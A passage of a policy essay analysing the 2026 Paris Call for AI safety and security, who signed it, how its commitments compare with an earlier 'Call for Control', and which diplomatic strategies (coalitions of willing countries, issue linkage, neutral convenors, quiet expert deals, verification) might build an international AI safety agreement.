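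French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, in person and by video, for the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first six signatories. The Dutch government's list a day later added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Neither list included any of the five countries whose publics were most worried in Pew's 2025 survey.

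Unlike the Call for Control, the Paris Call has companies among its signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

Including the companies seems to have weakened the wording. In the Call for Control, leaders asked for mandatory testing before release. In the Paris Call, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country that has none. The Call for Control proposed exploring a new institution, while the Paris Call proposes exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism"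 would help. The French safety organisation CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth.

But some of the Paris commitments go further than the earlier text. Developers promise to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use, and policymakers promise protected channels for whistleblowers. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own tests, before any release, so a promise about internal use addresses a danger that rules on selling AI would not cover.

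Even small details of the text seem not to have been settled. The version on the Canadian prime minister's site lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy add "verification" to that list, which is usually the most contentious part of an arms agreement.

The next large opportunity is Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global standards. Stanciuc reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) described the same plan after the Paris meeting. On 12 November Britain and Norway announced closer cooperation on AI security and international governance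 in the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The G20 includes the United States, China and India, which signed neither declaration. By 10 November, eight of its 19 member countries had signed at least one. But the G20 works by consensus, so Britain will need American agreement for any joint text. A British government that wants a success to announce could end up with wording mild enough for Trump to accept.

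### Which strategy could build a coalition?

A group of willing countries could write rules now and let others join later. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines worked this way. Canada and Norway, which have both signed the Call, led the effort, and more than 160 countries eventually joined without the United States, Russia or China. For AI, such a group could train inspectors, agree on how to classify incidents and require tests for any model sold in its markets. Companies might accept those tests to keep their customers there.

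The landmine treaty also shows how such a coalition can lose members. Finland, Estonia and Latvia have left it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they feared Russia, which had never joined. All three signed the Call for Control. A country might likewise leave an AI agreement if it had limited its own AI companies while a rival outside the group raced ahead. Few of the Call's signatories have a leading developer to limit, though, so joining demands little of them, and the United States and China can easily ignore their coalition.

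Negotiators could instead build the deal around things that more people already want, such as protection for jobs and, in poorer countries, access to AI. In the American test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs did best and messages about extinction did worst. Putnam called a related tactic synergistic linkage, in which adding a new issue to the talks makes an otherwise unacceptable deal acceptable. Kenya, for example, might back strict testing if the agreement also gave Kenyan universities computing power and a say in the standards. The Call already includes a sentence about not widening the gap in access, and de Mooij reports that equitable access was prominent in the UN speeches.

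But rules on jobs and access do little to prevent a loss of control. An agreement could satisfy worried office workers and development ministers without requiring any safety tests. Wider access can even add to the danger if it means sharing the weights of models that could help someone make a virus. Offering poorer countries expertise and a share of the benefits instead of the weights would avoid that problem, but it might disappoint governments that prefer China's open models.

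The choice of convenor could also affect who joins. People's trust in the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI varies so much between regions that none of the three would look neutral everywhere. Norway, Singapore or the UN might seem more neutral, but no one seems to have polled people on this. The UN has the widest membership, and all 193 member states met in Geneva in the summer of 2026 for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A trusted convenor might persuade China to take part, since China's stated objection is to exclusive groups. It would probably not change the American objection, which is to global governance itself.

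Outside China, American opinion matters most, because the leading American companies answer to American law. Most Americans already support safety standards, so campaigners have more to gain by making existing supporters care enough to vote on the issue than by winning over new ones. Congress could also act before any treaty exists. A law requiring testing of the most powerful models would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and other countries could then copy or recognise it.

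This strategy also has several problems. Warnings raise concern modestly, and the effect probably fades. The warnings that mobilise people tend to be about jobs or children. Concern about extinction has risen among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives, and Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax". If safety becomes a Democratic cause, a treaty becomes harder to pass. Hashim estimates that supporters would still need 11 Republican senators, the same number needed to override a veto.

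Governments could also negotiate quietly through experts without involving voters, which suits a subject that few people follow closely. The United States and China have already made a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to de Mooij. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed other limited agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Neither the deal nor these proposals would need a frightened public. A narrow deal between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could do more for safety than a declaration signed by a hundred countries.

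But agreements without public backing are easy to abandon. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump took the country out, Biden brought it back in, and Trump took it out again. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions about AI should come through democratic processes. People who already distrust technology executives might react badly if they learned that those executives had helped write the rules in private.

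Verification is likely to make public opinion matter anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for years after signing it. A ban on using AI to make such weapons would have the same flaw unless inspectors could enter private laboratories and examine models. Giving them that power in the United States would almost certainly take an act of Congress.
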